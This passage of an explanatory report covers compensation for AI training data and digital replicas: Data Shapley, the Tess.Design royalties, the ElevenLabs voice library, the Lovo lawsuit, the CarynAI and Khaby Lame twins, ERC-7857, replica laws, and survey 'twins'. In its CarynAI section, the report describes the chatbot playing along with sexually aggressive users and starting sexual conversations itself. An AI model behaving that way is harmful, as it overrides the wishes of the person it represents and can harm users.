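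This division looks less fair when many people hold interchangeable data than when two people hold different data. If a thousand people hold interchangeable data worth $60 in total, the developer gets $59.94 and the thousand share 6 cents, because the developer is essential and any one of them can be replaced. The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If a cloud company is equally essential and claims its own share, Ada's payment in the first example falls from $30 to $20.

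*TripleWin* (Ren, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the prices of data and models together, so higher demand for a model also raises payments for its data. But its formula takes the developer's profit margin as given. On revenue of $90, a 50% margin leaves about $60 for data, while a 200% margin leaves $30. The Shapley value then divides that amount among contributors, whether or not the margin is reasonable.

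It is also hard to decide what originality is worth. Data Shapley rewards Cleo for data that nobody else has, as long as it improves the test score. But if the test consists of typical writing, a very unusual writer's data may add little to the score.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that the market itself disadvantages such writers. In their model, a dominant AI company pays all creators too little to encourage the best work. Because it prefers representative data, it underpays the most original creators the most, which the paper calls the "originality penalty". A good AI model can make the problem worse over time. Creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and later models trained on that work get worse, even if the company keeps buying new material from people.

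Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and divides the money using weights inspired by a concept related to the Shapley value. Each creator's share would depend on how much her work benefits society, instead of how much it improves one company's test score, so original creators would no longer lose out. But the proposal assumes the intermediary has full information about the creators and their work. In practice, it would have to judge how much a strange new novel benefits society, possibly years before anyone else learns to imitate it.

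## Tess.Design and ElevenLabs: royalties for models of one person's style or voice

Most of the difficulties with Data Shapley disappear when each model belongs to one contributor. If a customer makes a picture with a model of Ada's drawing style, the credit goes to Ada, and the company only has to count the pictures made with each model. If a subscriber pays $20 for a month, half of which goes to artists, and makes 60 pictures with Ada's model and 40 with Cleo's, Ada gets $6 and Cleo gets $4.

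Counting uses also makes some kinds of cheating pointless. If Ada lists the same drawings under two names, customers split their use between the two models, and her total stays about the same. If she buys a subscription to raise her own count, she pays $20 and gets $10 back.

But the method is simple partly because it pays no royalty to the other people whose work went into Ada's model. The base model had learned to draw by training on a huge number of their pictures before the company fine-tuned it on Ada's drawings.

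### Tess.Design: half the revenue to the artist

Kapwing, a San Francisco company that makes an online video editor, ran an image marketplace called Tess.Design from May 2024 to January 2026. It published the results in *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art*. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures, but they were poor, so Kapwing had little reason to invent them.

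Kapwing fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, on works that each artist supplied. Creative Bloq's *Artists are collaborating with a new 'ethical' AI image generator* reported that each model needed 10 to 20 works in a consistent style, and that Tess opened with 15 artists and 22 models. Customers paid a subscription. Artists earned half of the revenue from the use of their models and could see on a dashboard how customers were using them. According to Kapwing's *Tess is the first AI image generator that pays artists*, an artist could list her model under her own name or a pseudonym, and clients who liked the style could contact her directly.

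Kapwing needed artists before it had customers, so it offered 25 founding artists advances of $300 to $4,000, depending on the quality of their portfolios and the size of their audiences. An advance is an early payment of royalties. The artist keeps it even if her royalties fall short of that amount, but she is paid nothing more until they exceed it.

In 20 months, 142 customers paid a total of $12,172, or about $86 each. Half of that, $6,086, comes to about $165 for each of the roughly 37 artists who eventually joined. Even the smallest advance, $300, was nearly twice that. A popular artist could still have earned more than a $300 advance with only 5% of all use, but no artist earned more than her advance.

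Kapwing paid artists $18,000 in advances, about three times their half of the revenue and more than customers spent in total. In practice, the advances turned the royalty into a single fee, which left the artists who received them better off. Kapwing estimates its direct loss at about $7,000, not counting staff time.

### Why most artists refused

Kapwing first approached 11 illustration agencies, and none agreed to take part. It then spent about six weeks writing to 325 artists, mostly magazine illustrators with a distinctive style. Of these, 6.5% joined, 22.4% refused outright, 20.8% showed some interest but never committed, and half did not reply. About 15 more artists joined later through the website or a referral.

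Some of those who refused objected to AI itself or believed that people should make art by hand, so a higher royalty would probably not have changed their minds.

Others were afraid that their style would lose its value if anyone could use it. One did not want it "used by a cigarette brand". This fear makes economic sense, because an illustrator who charges $800 for a magazine drawing would lose almost five times the average Tess artist's share if a single commission went to her own model. More successful artists have more to lose, so a marketplace that offers everyone the same percentage will have trouble attracting the most valuable styles. Kapwing's larger advances partly addressed this. By contrast, some of the artists who joined hoped the model would take over repetitive commissions, such as gift tags and wine labels.

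Artists also feared for their reputations. One had seen others "get fried" for saying they were interested in AI. Such social pressure can hold a boycott together without a contract, whereas the two sisters in the earlier example could not hold together without one. But the artists were withholding less than it seemed, because people could already use image models trained on scraped pictures to imitate many illustrators without paying them.

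### Why Tess closed

Kapwing's first explanation is legal. A large American media company considered Tess as an alternative to banning AI images, but its lawyers blocked the deal because courts had not yet settled how copyright applies to AI. Kapwing and the law firm Fenwick had argued that every picture made with Tess took on the artist's look, so the artist owned the copyright and could license it to the customer. This argument was doubtful because American copyright law does not protect a style and requires a human author. The artists' consent also did not cover the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

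Legal doubt is a good explanation for losing that contract but a weaker one for having only 142 customers, because Midjourney and other image generators attracted far more without offering clearer rights. Kapwing mentions surveys in which consumers said that artists deserve payment when AI copies their style, but few consumers bought a service that paid artists. Similarly, people in the privacy experiments often gave up privacy they said they valued for little in return.

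Kapwing also blames poor timing and its own divided attention. It had counted on artists to promote Tess, but they didn't, and the reaction on Twitter was mostly hostile. It believes Tess might have grown with a dedicated team. But revenue averaged only $609 a month, and paying 37 artists $300 a month each would have taken monthly revenue of $22,200, about 36 times as much. Kapwing stresses to other founders how hard it is to recruit artists, but with one artist for every four customers, Tess seems to have had a bigger problem with demand.

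Kapwing moved the most useful parts of Tess into its AI assistant, where artists can set up a private tool that imitates their style from reference images. Only the artist uses the tool, so there are no royalties. Other companies are still trying to win artists over. *Is paying artists enough to convince them to embrace AI?* describes a new wave of start-ups, including the video generator Pippa, that present themselves as more ethical than their competitors.

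### ElevenLabs: how a voice gets into the library

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI speech software, has had much more success with voices. Its Voice Library lets customers choose a contributor's cloned voice for an audiobook, advertisement, video game or telephone agent. The contributor earns money when paying customers use the voice.

To make the clone, a contributor needs a plan that ElevenLabs has priced at $22 a month. She uploads at least 30 minutes of clean speech, preferably two or three hours. She must then read a short text aloud within a set time so that the company can check that her voice matches the recordings, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Voice Actor Payouts*. Training usually takes a few hours, and staff review the result before it appears in the library. The library does not accept quick clones made from short samples or voices that a computer invented, according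 to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*.

The reading test gives much better evidence of consent than a clause in which the uploader promises that everyone agreed. Someone who has only found recordings of an actor online should fail it. It may offer less protection against someone who can imitate the actor's voice with other software during the test.

### What a use pays

ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make* gives a default royalty of about 1.1 to 3 cents per thousand characters of text, or roughly a minute of speech. A novel of 70,000 words has about 400,000 characters, so the contributor whose voice narrates it would earn between $4.40 and $12. ElevenLabs says an independent author can produce a full audiobook for under $100 in credits. At 3 cents, a contributor needs about twelve hours of paid use to recover one month's $22 subscription.

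Other buyers pay more per minute than ElevenLabs. Kits AI's *Monitoring your earnings* lists 20 cents for each minute of audio that a customer downloads from a contributor's voice model. Neon paid 15 cents a minute for phone calls, also a much higher rate, but callers earned it only while they talked, whereas thousands of customers can use a cloned voice at once. In March 2024, the highest earner in the ElevenLabs library made about $4,000 a month. At 3 cents per thousand characters, that is about 2,200 hours of speech, or about three times the number of hours in a month.

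The current terms, in ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), give the company most of the control over price. Rewards depend on factors that ElevenLabs chooses, including the customer's subscription and the number of characters of text. Voice owners earn nothing when customers on free plans use their voices. They earn at most one cent a minute, or 60 cents an hour, when telephone agents use them. This limit could matter a great deal, because ElevenLabs (2026) reports that it has launched 10 million conversational agents.

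ElevenLabs' 2025 terms let contributors choose between a default rate and one they set themselves, but the March 2026 version has only the default. The company's marketing still describes contributors as choosing a "price tier". Contributors also agree that ElevenLabs and its customers owe them no other royalties, and the company may suspend their payments at its discretion. To be paid, they need a paid subscription and, in most countries, more than $10 in earnings, according to ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?*.

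### Withdrawing a voice

ElevenLabs hosts the models, so it can switch off a voice. When a contributor shares her voice, she chooses a notice period, from zero to two years, that determines how soon ElevenLabs switches it off. A longer period may bring a higher rate. She can lengthen the period later but not shorten it.

Suppose a narrator chooses a two-year notice period and withdraws her voice after a month. New customers can no longer find it, but those who had already added it to their accounts can make new recordings for two more years and keep all their recordings permanently. Choosing no notice period would let her withdraw much more effectively but earn her a lower rate, so ElevenLabs in effect pays contributors to give up some of their power to withdraw.

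ElevenLabs contributors can turn on a filter that checks customers' text for prohibited subjects, though the company does not guarantee that it will catch everything. The filter does not apply to customers who added the voice before it was turned on, so a contributor who wants it to cover every customer needs to turn it on before sharing the voice.

People who live in Illinois cannot take part. The terms give no reason, but it is probably because Illinois has a biometric privacy law that bars companies from profiting from a person's voiceprint.

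### Who earns the money

ElevenLabs' *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts* announced the first million dollars in 2024, the year payments began. The total reached $11 million by November 2025 and over $22 million six months later, shared among more than 10,400 people, or about $2,100 each. Over those last six months, the average was about $176 a month per person, slightly more than the average Tess artist's total share over all 20 months.

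ElevenLabs has not published a median, and the average could be far above what a typical contributor earns. If a hundred people had earned $100,000 each, everyone else would have averaged about $1,165. Some contributors do earn a lot. Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month* repeats an ElevenLabs statement about its top earners. The company also chose successful contributors to profile, including Simon Patrick, a British audiobook producer who makes a full-time living from his voice, and Jessica Anne Bogart, an actor who earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting.

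The library's design probably adds to the inequality. ElevenLabs also signs separate deals with some actors, in which it pays them fees in advance and puts their voices in the default list that every user sees. Customers in a hurry are likely to pick from that list, much as the MIT students tended to take the first digital wallet they were offered.

All these payout figures, including those that news sites repeat, come from the company, and no independent audit has confirmed them. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $600 million. If that is a yearly figure, contributors received a little under 4% of it in the latest six months. This share is not directly comparable to the 50% that Tess offered, because many ElevenLabs customers use their own cloned voices or other products that involve no contributor.

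### Why voices found buyers

ElevenLabs' most obvious advantage is that its voices replace something expensive. Patrick found that recording an audiobook conventionally would cost over $3,000. A small author who could never have paid that might easily pay $100. A publisher that wanted a cheap illustration in 2024 could already choose from several image generators, and seldom needed a particular artist's style.

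ElevenLabs also added its voice library to speech software that people were already paying for, so users could find new voices without advertising. Tess had to persuade people to buy a separate subscription.

Narrators may also be easier to recruit than illustrators, because they can use an invented name and few listeners will recognise them. ElevenLabs says Bogart was the first professional actor to join under her real name, which suggests that others preferred not to. Tess also allowed pseudonyms, but a magazine illustrator's style is often recognisable without a signature. One person can also perform many characters, and Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, has 20 voices in the library.

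We can't tell from two companies which of these advantages mattered most. Success also weakens contributors' position, because a large library makes each of them easier to replace. ElevenLabs lets customers upload a recording and search for similar voices, so if a British narrator left the library over a cut in her rate, a customer could find another who sounds much the same. Only a contributor whose own voice draws customers would have much bargaining power. The price might be very different for a famous person who sells rights in a whole persona.

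### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo: cloning beyond what was agreed

A company that wants voices can also buy ordinary recordings and clone the speakers without telling them. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accuse the speech company Lovo of doing this. J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the facts as the actors allege them, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the complaint is true.

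Both actors sold recordings through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. In 2019 an anonymous buyer told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and that only people inside the company would hear them. She received $400. In 2020 another buyer promised Lehrman that his recordings would be used only for internal, academic research, and paid him $1,200. At Lehrman's request, the buyer guaranteed not to use them for anything else. The actors later learned that both buyers worked for Lovo.

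In July 2023 the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast. Lovo was offering subscribers clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors say that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and that customers may have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects. Lovo replied that it had permission, sales were negligible and it had removed both voices, but the actors say they remained available.

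Even if paid in full, royalties might not have brought Lehrman much more than his fee. If customers had made 200,000 recordings of a thousand characters each, he would have earned between $2,200 and $6,000 at ElevenLabs' default rates. Losing work to his own voice clone and having no choice about what it said may have harmed him more.

### What the court allowed

On 10 July 2025, Oetken let the main claims go ahead. The actors could sue for breach of contract because the messages on Fiverr, including the questions they had asked before sending their recordings, could form a binding contract even though Lovo's staff had used anonymous accounts. Fiverr's standard terms also helped the actors, because buyers must pay extra to use a voice in advertising and Lovo had not done so.

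They could also sue under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids companies from using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law covers digital copies only of dead people, whom a 2021 amendment mentions. Oetken disagreed, since state courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images of living people. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo either. The law normally allows only a year to sue, but Oetken thought new clips made with the clones might restart that period.

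The actors had much less success with their copyright claims. Copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a voice, and the statute expressly permits new recordings that imitate an old one, so the claim about the clones' output failed. Sage could sue over a piece of her actual recording that Lovo had played to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he allowed them to rewrite it. Their trademark and fraud claims also failed.

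The ruling also matters to people who buy cloned voices. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights, but Oetken found that under New York law those subscribers could be liable for using a voice without the actor's consent. He let the actors sue Lovo under consumer protection law for misleading its customers. A business that understood this risk would have good reason to pay more for a voice from a library that checks consent.

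### How bankruptcy stopped the case

The actors filed a new complaint three weeks after the ruling, according to the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training. The hearing was due on 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) said that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Oetken formally stayed the case the next day.

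Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. The liabilities evidently include little or nothing for the lawsuit. If the actors won, about $227,000 would be available to pay them, less the costs of the bankruptcy, unless an insurer or somebody else had to pay. They had also hoped to represent every other actor whose voice Lovo used without permission, and all of them would have to share that money. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* adds that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which means creditors should expect little or nothing.

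The stay also blocks attempts to take control of Lovo's property. While it lasts, Lehrman and Sage probably cannot use their lawsuit to make anyone delete the clones.

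## CarynAI and Khaby Lame: reselling an AI copy of a person

Unlike Lehrman and Sage, who say they never agreed to let anyone clone them, the American influencer Caryn Marjorie did agree, but she still lost control of the result. In May 2023 a company called Forever Voices released CarynAI, a chatbot that imitated Marjorie, on the messaging app Telegram. Fans paid $1 a minute to send it text or audio messages, and it could answer in her voice. They spent $70,000 in the first week, according to The Conversation. That is about 1,167 hours of conversation, or an average of seven fans using it at any time.

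Marjorie had expected CarynAI to talk to fans much as she would. But users became sexually aggressive, and the chatbot went along with them. It also started sexual conversations. Marjorie later called many of the chat logs she read "so scary that I wouldn't even want to talk about it".

At this stage Forever Voices ran the model, so Marjorie depended on the company to change how it behaved. She could control the use of her name only by withdrawing her permission. Marjorie could read at least part of the logs of users' messages. Some users had confessed their innermost thoughts, perhaps without realising that the real Marjorie might see them.

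In October 2023 police arrested John Meyer, the founder of Forever Voices, for allegedly trying to set his own apartment on fire. CarynAI stopped working on 23 October, and 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reported that the company's other chatbots were down too. Marjorie still had her name and audience but no longer had a working chatbot. She said she had ended her relationship with Forever Voices and would "push CarynAI forward".

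She then sold the rights to use her digital version to BanterAI, a start-up that offered "AI phone calls" with influencers. BanterAI's version ran in a web browser and was supposed to be friendly rather than romantic. Users again became sexually aggressive, and the chatbot again played along, which disturbed Marjorie more than what the users said.

Forever Voices kept running its own version of CarynAI, which The Conversation calls "rogue", so for a time there were two. Marjorie had sold BanterAI the rights to use her persona, so only its version had her permission, but the sale did not remove the software from Forever Voices' servers.

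Marjorie closed the BanterAI version in early 2024, less than eight months after the original launch, because she felt she no longer controlled her AI persona. Closing a chatbot does not delete its logs, so either company could have kept its users' messages. Thousands of people had written to the chatbot, and Marjorie had no way to retrieve their messages.

### Khaby Lame: a deal announced as complete

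Khaby Lame, a Senegalese-Italian comedian, has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, where he became famous for silent videos that mock needlessly complicated "life hacks". On 9 January 2026 Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong printing firm listed on Nasdaq, announced plans to buy control of Step Distinctive, a company that manages Lame's brand. It would pay with 75 million new shares, which it valued at between $900 million and $975 million, according to Sherwood News.

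Two days later the buyer, Rich Sparkle Holdings, described the purchase as complete in a press release, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026). Many outlets then reported the sale as finished, as Angelo (2026) did in *Getting deported by Trump can’t stop top influencer Khaby Lame*.

According to the release, Lame also authorised the use of his "Face ID, Voice ID, and behavioral models" to develop a digital twin that would host shopping broadcasts in several languages and at any hour. A multilingual talking host is an odd fit for Lame, whose videos work across countries because he hardly ever speaks.

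Anhui Xiaoheiyang, a Chinese live-shopping company, would have exclusive worldwide rights to run Lame's commercial business for 36 months, including developing his digital twin. *Khaby Lame sells his image rights to create AI-powered digital twins* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) instead describes Rich Sparkle as the holder of the exclusive rights. The difference would matter to Lame if the twin promoted something he disliked. As a large shareholder in Rich Sparkle, he might have some influence over that company, but he could influence Anhui Xiaoheiyang only through a contract.

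Rich Sparkle's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, contradict its press release. According to Inc. Arabia, the terms in one filing made the agreement void if the parties had not met or waived its conditions by 28 February. In another filing, on 31 March, Rich Sparkle acknowledged that the deal was incomplete. TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reports that the deal still depended on due diligence (a check of the business before purchase) and the stock exchange's approval. The parties may therefore have extended the February deadline, but TheWrap found no filing showing that Lame's company had received the 75 million shares.

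Rich Sparkle's share price rose more than 250% on the day of the first announcement and later reached nearly $180, according to Complex. It had fallen to $8.52 by the time of TheWrap's report in April. Several large brokers restricted or blocked trading in the shares. Two of the experts TheWrap interviewed compared the affair to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which people talk up a cheap share and sell it once the price rises. One of them, Alicia Weaver of the media agency Mediassociates, doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part.

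In March Rich Sparkle also filed papers that would let existing shareholders resell about 3.75 million shares, according to Benzinga's *Rich Sparkle Holdings Files Prospectus For Resale Of 3,751,755 Shares* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of its shares at the time. Such filings are routine and do not prove that anyone manipulated the price.

Lame has since removed Rich Sparkle's stock symbol from his Instagram and TikTok profiles. In July 2026 Holafly, which sells mobile data plans to travellers, announced in *Der weltweit meistgefolgte TikTok-Creator Khaby Lame wird globaler Markenbotschafter bei Holafly* (2026) that he had become its global ambassador. This does not prove that the earlier deal failed. According to the January release, the Chinese company Anhui Xiaoheiyang would have exclusive control of his brand endorsements, so it could have arranged the Holafly contract. But without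 a filing that confirms completion, it is safest to assume that the sale never closed and that Lame never received the shares.

If the agreement has lapsed, Rich Sparkle and its partner have presumably lost permission to make a twin. They would still have any face scans or voice recordings that Lame already supplied, unless they deleted them.

### Why $975 million is not the price of a twin

The headline figure of $975 million comes from multiplying 75 million shares by $13. Nobody offered Lame that amount in cash, and he could not have sold that many shares at close to that price.

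Rich Sparkle was worth close to $50 million when it went public in 2025 at $4 a share, according to Black Enterprise, which implies about 12.5 million shares. The deal would have added 75 million new shares, for a total of about 87.5 million. If Lame's company had added nothing to the value of the business, each share would then have been worth about 57 cents, and the new shares about $43 million in total. For each share to be worth $13, Lame's company would have had to add almost $1.1 billion. The $975 million figure therefore depends on the assumption that his company is extremely valuable, so it cannot be used as evidence of that value.

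Lame would not have received all the new shares either. He owned 49% of Step Distinctive, according to Sherwood News. If its owners divided the shares in proportion to their stakes, he would have had 36.75 million, or about two-fifths of the combined company. That might have been enough to control it, but he would not have been the majority shareholder, although the European Commission's IP Helpdesk called him that.

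As well as an AI twin, the price covered a stake in Lame's endorsements, online shops, live broadcasts and planned lines of perfume and clothing. Rich Sparkle did not publish a separate price for the right to copy his face, voice and behaviour.

To justify the deal, Rich Sparkle forecast sales of more than $4 billion a year. Its revenue in 2024 was less than $6 million. Lame has about 360 million followers across all platforms, so each would have to buy an average of about $11 worth of goods a year to meet the forecast. Many people follow him on more than one platform, which would raise the amount per person. The company would also have to pay for the goods, delivery and advertising out of those sales.

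CarynAI's earnings are a more realistic guide to what fans have paid for a twin. If it had matched its first week's $70,000 every week for 36 months, the total would have been about $11 million, and the first week of a novelty is probably not typical. Meta introduced chatbots based on celebrities such as Tom Brady and Kendall Jenner in 2023, but dropped them in less than a year because few users were interested, according to Angelo. Evidence of demand is better for twins that sell goods, as Inc. Arabia reports that digital avatars are booming in Chinese online shopping. But these avatars need not look like anyone famous, so their popularity does not show how much Lame's face would add.

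Edward Klaris, a lawyer interviewed by TheWrap, advises creators to ask for guaranteed payments and minimum royalties. The artists on Tess.Design had this kind of protection, because they kept their advances even though few customers came. Lame's payment was entirely in shares, so he would have borne much of the risk that the twin or his buyer would fail.

### What has to change hands

A company that buys a working twin like CarynAI from another company needs the model's weights, or an adapter and the base model it was trained on. If the seller fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's online service, the weights usually stay on the developer's servers, so the seller has no file to hand over. The buyer would then have to take over the seller's account, if the developer allows it, or train a new twin from the original recordings and messages.

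The seller must also supply the written instructions for the model's behaviour. A few sentences can turn a friendly companion into a flirtatious one, so a buyer who rewrites the instructions may end up with a twin that the person never approved, even though the weights are unchanged.

Many twins also have a memory, a store of earlier conversations that the model can search. A fan who has talked to a twin every night for a year will expect it to remember her name and her divorce. The memory is therefore valuable to the buyer, but it consists largely of the users' private information rather than the influencer's. The seller could protect the users by leaving it out of the sale, but the twin would then have no record of its conversations with its best customers.

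The twin also needs account keys, the passwords and secret codes that let it send messages, post videos and take payments. These are the only part a seller can fully give up, because an old password stops working once the buyer replaces it, while a copy of the weights on the seller's computer would still work. Control of the accounts may be worth more than the model. A Telegram chatbot works through a secret code that the account's owner can replace at any time, so whoever has the account can connect a different model and keep the subscribers.

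Finally, the buyer needs the influencer's consent, which is separate from the files. If the influencer gave permission only to the first company, a buyer can receive every file and still have no right to use them. Marjorie could also give BanterAI permission to use her persona even if Forever Voices did not hand over its model.

### What a seller can keep and a buyer can rebuild

A seller who keeps a copy of her AI twin can compete with the buyer, and this risk lowers the price even for honest sellers. Suppose a twin would earn its buyer $100,000 if nobody else had a copy, but $40,000 if the seller secretly ran one. A buyer who thinks the two cases are equally likely will pay at most $70,000. A seller who deletes her copy therefore loses up to $30,000 because she can't prove she deleted it.

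A licensee can also recreate the twin after the licence ends. If Lame's twin had run for 36 months, the licensee would have had thousands of hours of video of it by the end. It could have deleted the original model and still trained a new one on those videos. A careful contract would therefore cover the twin's output and any later model trained on it, as well as the files that Lame supplied.

Contracts can require both sides to delete their copies, allow inspections and set a fixed penalty for each breach. A seller can also make small, distinctive changes to each buyer's copy to trace leaks. These measures make cheating riskier, but an inspector may miss a copy stored off the company's servers, such as on a hard drive.

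Hosted access avoids some of these problems. If a trusted third company runs the twin, it can transfer control from the seller to the buyer without giving either of them the weights. ElevenLabs' voice library works somewhat like this. However, hosted access makes both sides depend on the host, as Marjorie did.

### ERC-7857: selling an encrypted agent

In 2025, developers at 0G Labs, which builds blockchain software for AI, proposed ERC-7857, a technical standard for selling AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It adapts the non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record of who owns a particular item. An ordinary NFT often points to a public file, such as a picture. An agent's owner would not want to publish its weights and memory, but if she encrypts them and sells the token, the buyer cannot open the files.

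ERC-7857 links the sale of the token to the delivery of a key. Suppose Ada sells her twin to Ben. The sale works as follows:

1. Ada has encrypted the twin's files with a key. The files are stored outside the blockchain, while the token holds their hashes, short codes calculated from the files that change if anyone alters them.
2. Ada gives her key to a program inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed hardware that Vana uses to check data.
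3. The program opens the files, checks them against the hashes and encrypts them again with a new key.
4. It locks the new key so that only Ben can open it, and signs a statement that it has done all this correctly.
5. The blockchain checks the statement and records Ben as the new owner.

The standard also allows a zero-knowledge proof instead of the sealed hardware. This kind of mathematical proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. With this method, Ada also knows the new key, so Ben needs to encrypt the files again after the sale.

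ERC-7857 ensures that Ben receives the files listed in the token without Ada having to publish them. It also lets an owner authorise other people to use an agent without giving them its files. But while the blockchain can confirm that Ben received a readable copy, it can't confirm that Ada kept none. She had the original key and probably trained the twin on her own computer, so she could have saved an unencrypted version before the sale.

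Encryption also can't show that the twin is any good or that the person it copies consented. A badly trained model has as valid a hash as a good one. Someone could also train a model on Marjorie's videos without her permission, encrypt it and sell it with valid proofs. A token could include a consent form signed with her digital key, but buyers would still have to check that the key was hers and that she had not withdrawn her permission.

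The best protection against retained copies would be to create the twin inside sealed hardware and never let the weights leave, so Ada would have no readable copy to keep. This would make exclusive ownership much more believable, but a determined attacker might break into the hardware, and Ada could still train another twin on her original recordings.

### What the law requires of the contract

If technology cannot guarantee that a seller or buyer keeps to the terms, much depends on which terms a court will enforce. California's AB 2602, which took effect in 2025, cancels some contract clauses that allow a digital replica, a highly realistic computer-generated version of someone's voice or appearance. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services. A court can refuse to enforce a clause if all of these are true:

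- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated terms for the replica nor a union whose agreement covers replicas.

AB 2602 therefore mainly protects someone who signs a vague contract without help. If a lawyer negotiated the replica terms for a star like Lame and the contract stated them clearly, he could not use this law to escape them however broad they were.

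It is also uncertain how the law would apply to a chatbot like CarynAI. Marjorie could not have talked to fans for 1,167 hours in a week, because a week has only 168, so a company could argue that most of the chatbot's conversations did not replace work she "would otherwise have performed" herself. This argument gets stronger the more a digital twin can do that the person it copies could not. Marjorie could reply that talking to fans is her job, and that the chatbot does it in her place.

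New York has had a very similar contract rule since January 2025, in addition to the Civil Rights Law that Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo. A newer New York law, in effect since June 2026, makes advertisers disclose when they use a "synthetic performer". But it covers only computer-made performers whom nobody would recognise as a particular real person, so an advertisement with Lame's twin would not need a label.

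Actors have won more detailed terms through SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union. Its 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, which ran until June 2026, required an actor's consent and a reasonably specific description of how a studio would use her replica. If a studio made a replica during her employment and used it for new scenes, it generally had to pay her for the days she would have worked. Under the union's 2025 video game agreement, performers can also suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, so that companies cannot replace strikers with their own replicas. Marjorie and Lame could not rely on these terms because the agreements bind only companies that have signed them.

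The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. A living person could license this right but not sell it outright. Each licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and an adult's licence could last at most ten years. Lame's 36 months would fit within this limit. Online platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas once notified, so Marjorie could have complained to the platform instead of relying on Forever Voices to stop.

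Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give everyone, famous or not, a similar right through copyright law. The law would let people object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The proposal makes exceptions for parody and satire. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026.

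All these replica rules mainly cover how a person looks and sounds. CarynAI's audio messages could fall under them, but its text messages probably would not, however closely they imitated Marjorie. California's older publicity law would help her if a company used her name to sell the chatbot, since it forbids using a person's name commercially without consent. A company that sold a text-only copy of her under an invented name would be much harder to stop.

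## Simile and Brox: simulated versions of survey respondents

Market research companies already sell text-only copies of ordinary people. Like Verb's twins, these copies answer companies' questions in place of real respondents.

### From an interview to a simulated answer

The best-documented method comes from Stanford University. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer first asked for their life story, then moved on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. It had 99 scripted questions and made up an average of 82 more in response to their answers. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. They also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in short experiments.

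The twin is a text file that a general-purpose model reads before each answer, so making one from the interview requires no fine-tuning. In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues put the full interview transcript in Claude Opus 5.5's prompt, added up to four new questions and told the model to answer as that person would. They could also add the person's survey answers, except those to the questions they wanted to test.

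The model can find some answers in the transcript but has to infer others. If a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, her twin can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. In a sample of 200 participants, the interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model relies mostly on general information about people.

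### What the two companies sell

Three researchers from the study, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, later co-founded Simile. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, then added data from a few million more through the polling company Gallup and other partners. Customers choose a population on a website and question its members' AI twins, and they pay more for a larger panel.

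CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used Simile's twins of 400,000 people to study why patients do not take their medicine. Most of these twins are presumably based on records much less detailed than a two-hour interview. CVS's investment arm owns part of Simile, so the project is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by an unconnected company.

Simile's competitor Brox has 60,000 twins of people it recruited and interviewed. According to EMARKETER's *Brox’s 60,000 digital humans could reshape how brands predict behavior*, a subscription costs between $100,000 and $1.5 million a year and covers unlimited questions. Each customer therefore pays about $1.70 to $25 per twin per year.

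### What participants earn and agree to

Brox pays people for interviews. The only available figure, $20 to $150 a person depending on the number of interviews, comes from *AI Is Now Creating Digital Twins Of Your Personality And Habits*, a thewinepress newsletter that repeats another outlet's report. The newsletter also gives a lower starting price for customers, $25,000, so its figures may be out of date. If they are roughly right, interviewing all 60,000 people cost Brox between $1.2 million and $9 million. One customer on the most expensive plan would cover the lower sum in a year, and six would cover the higher one.

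Brox says its participants consented, but it does not appear to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether participants can withdraw or find out what companies ask their twins.

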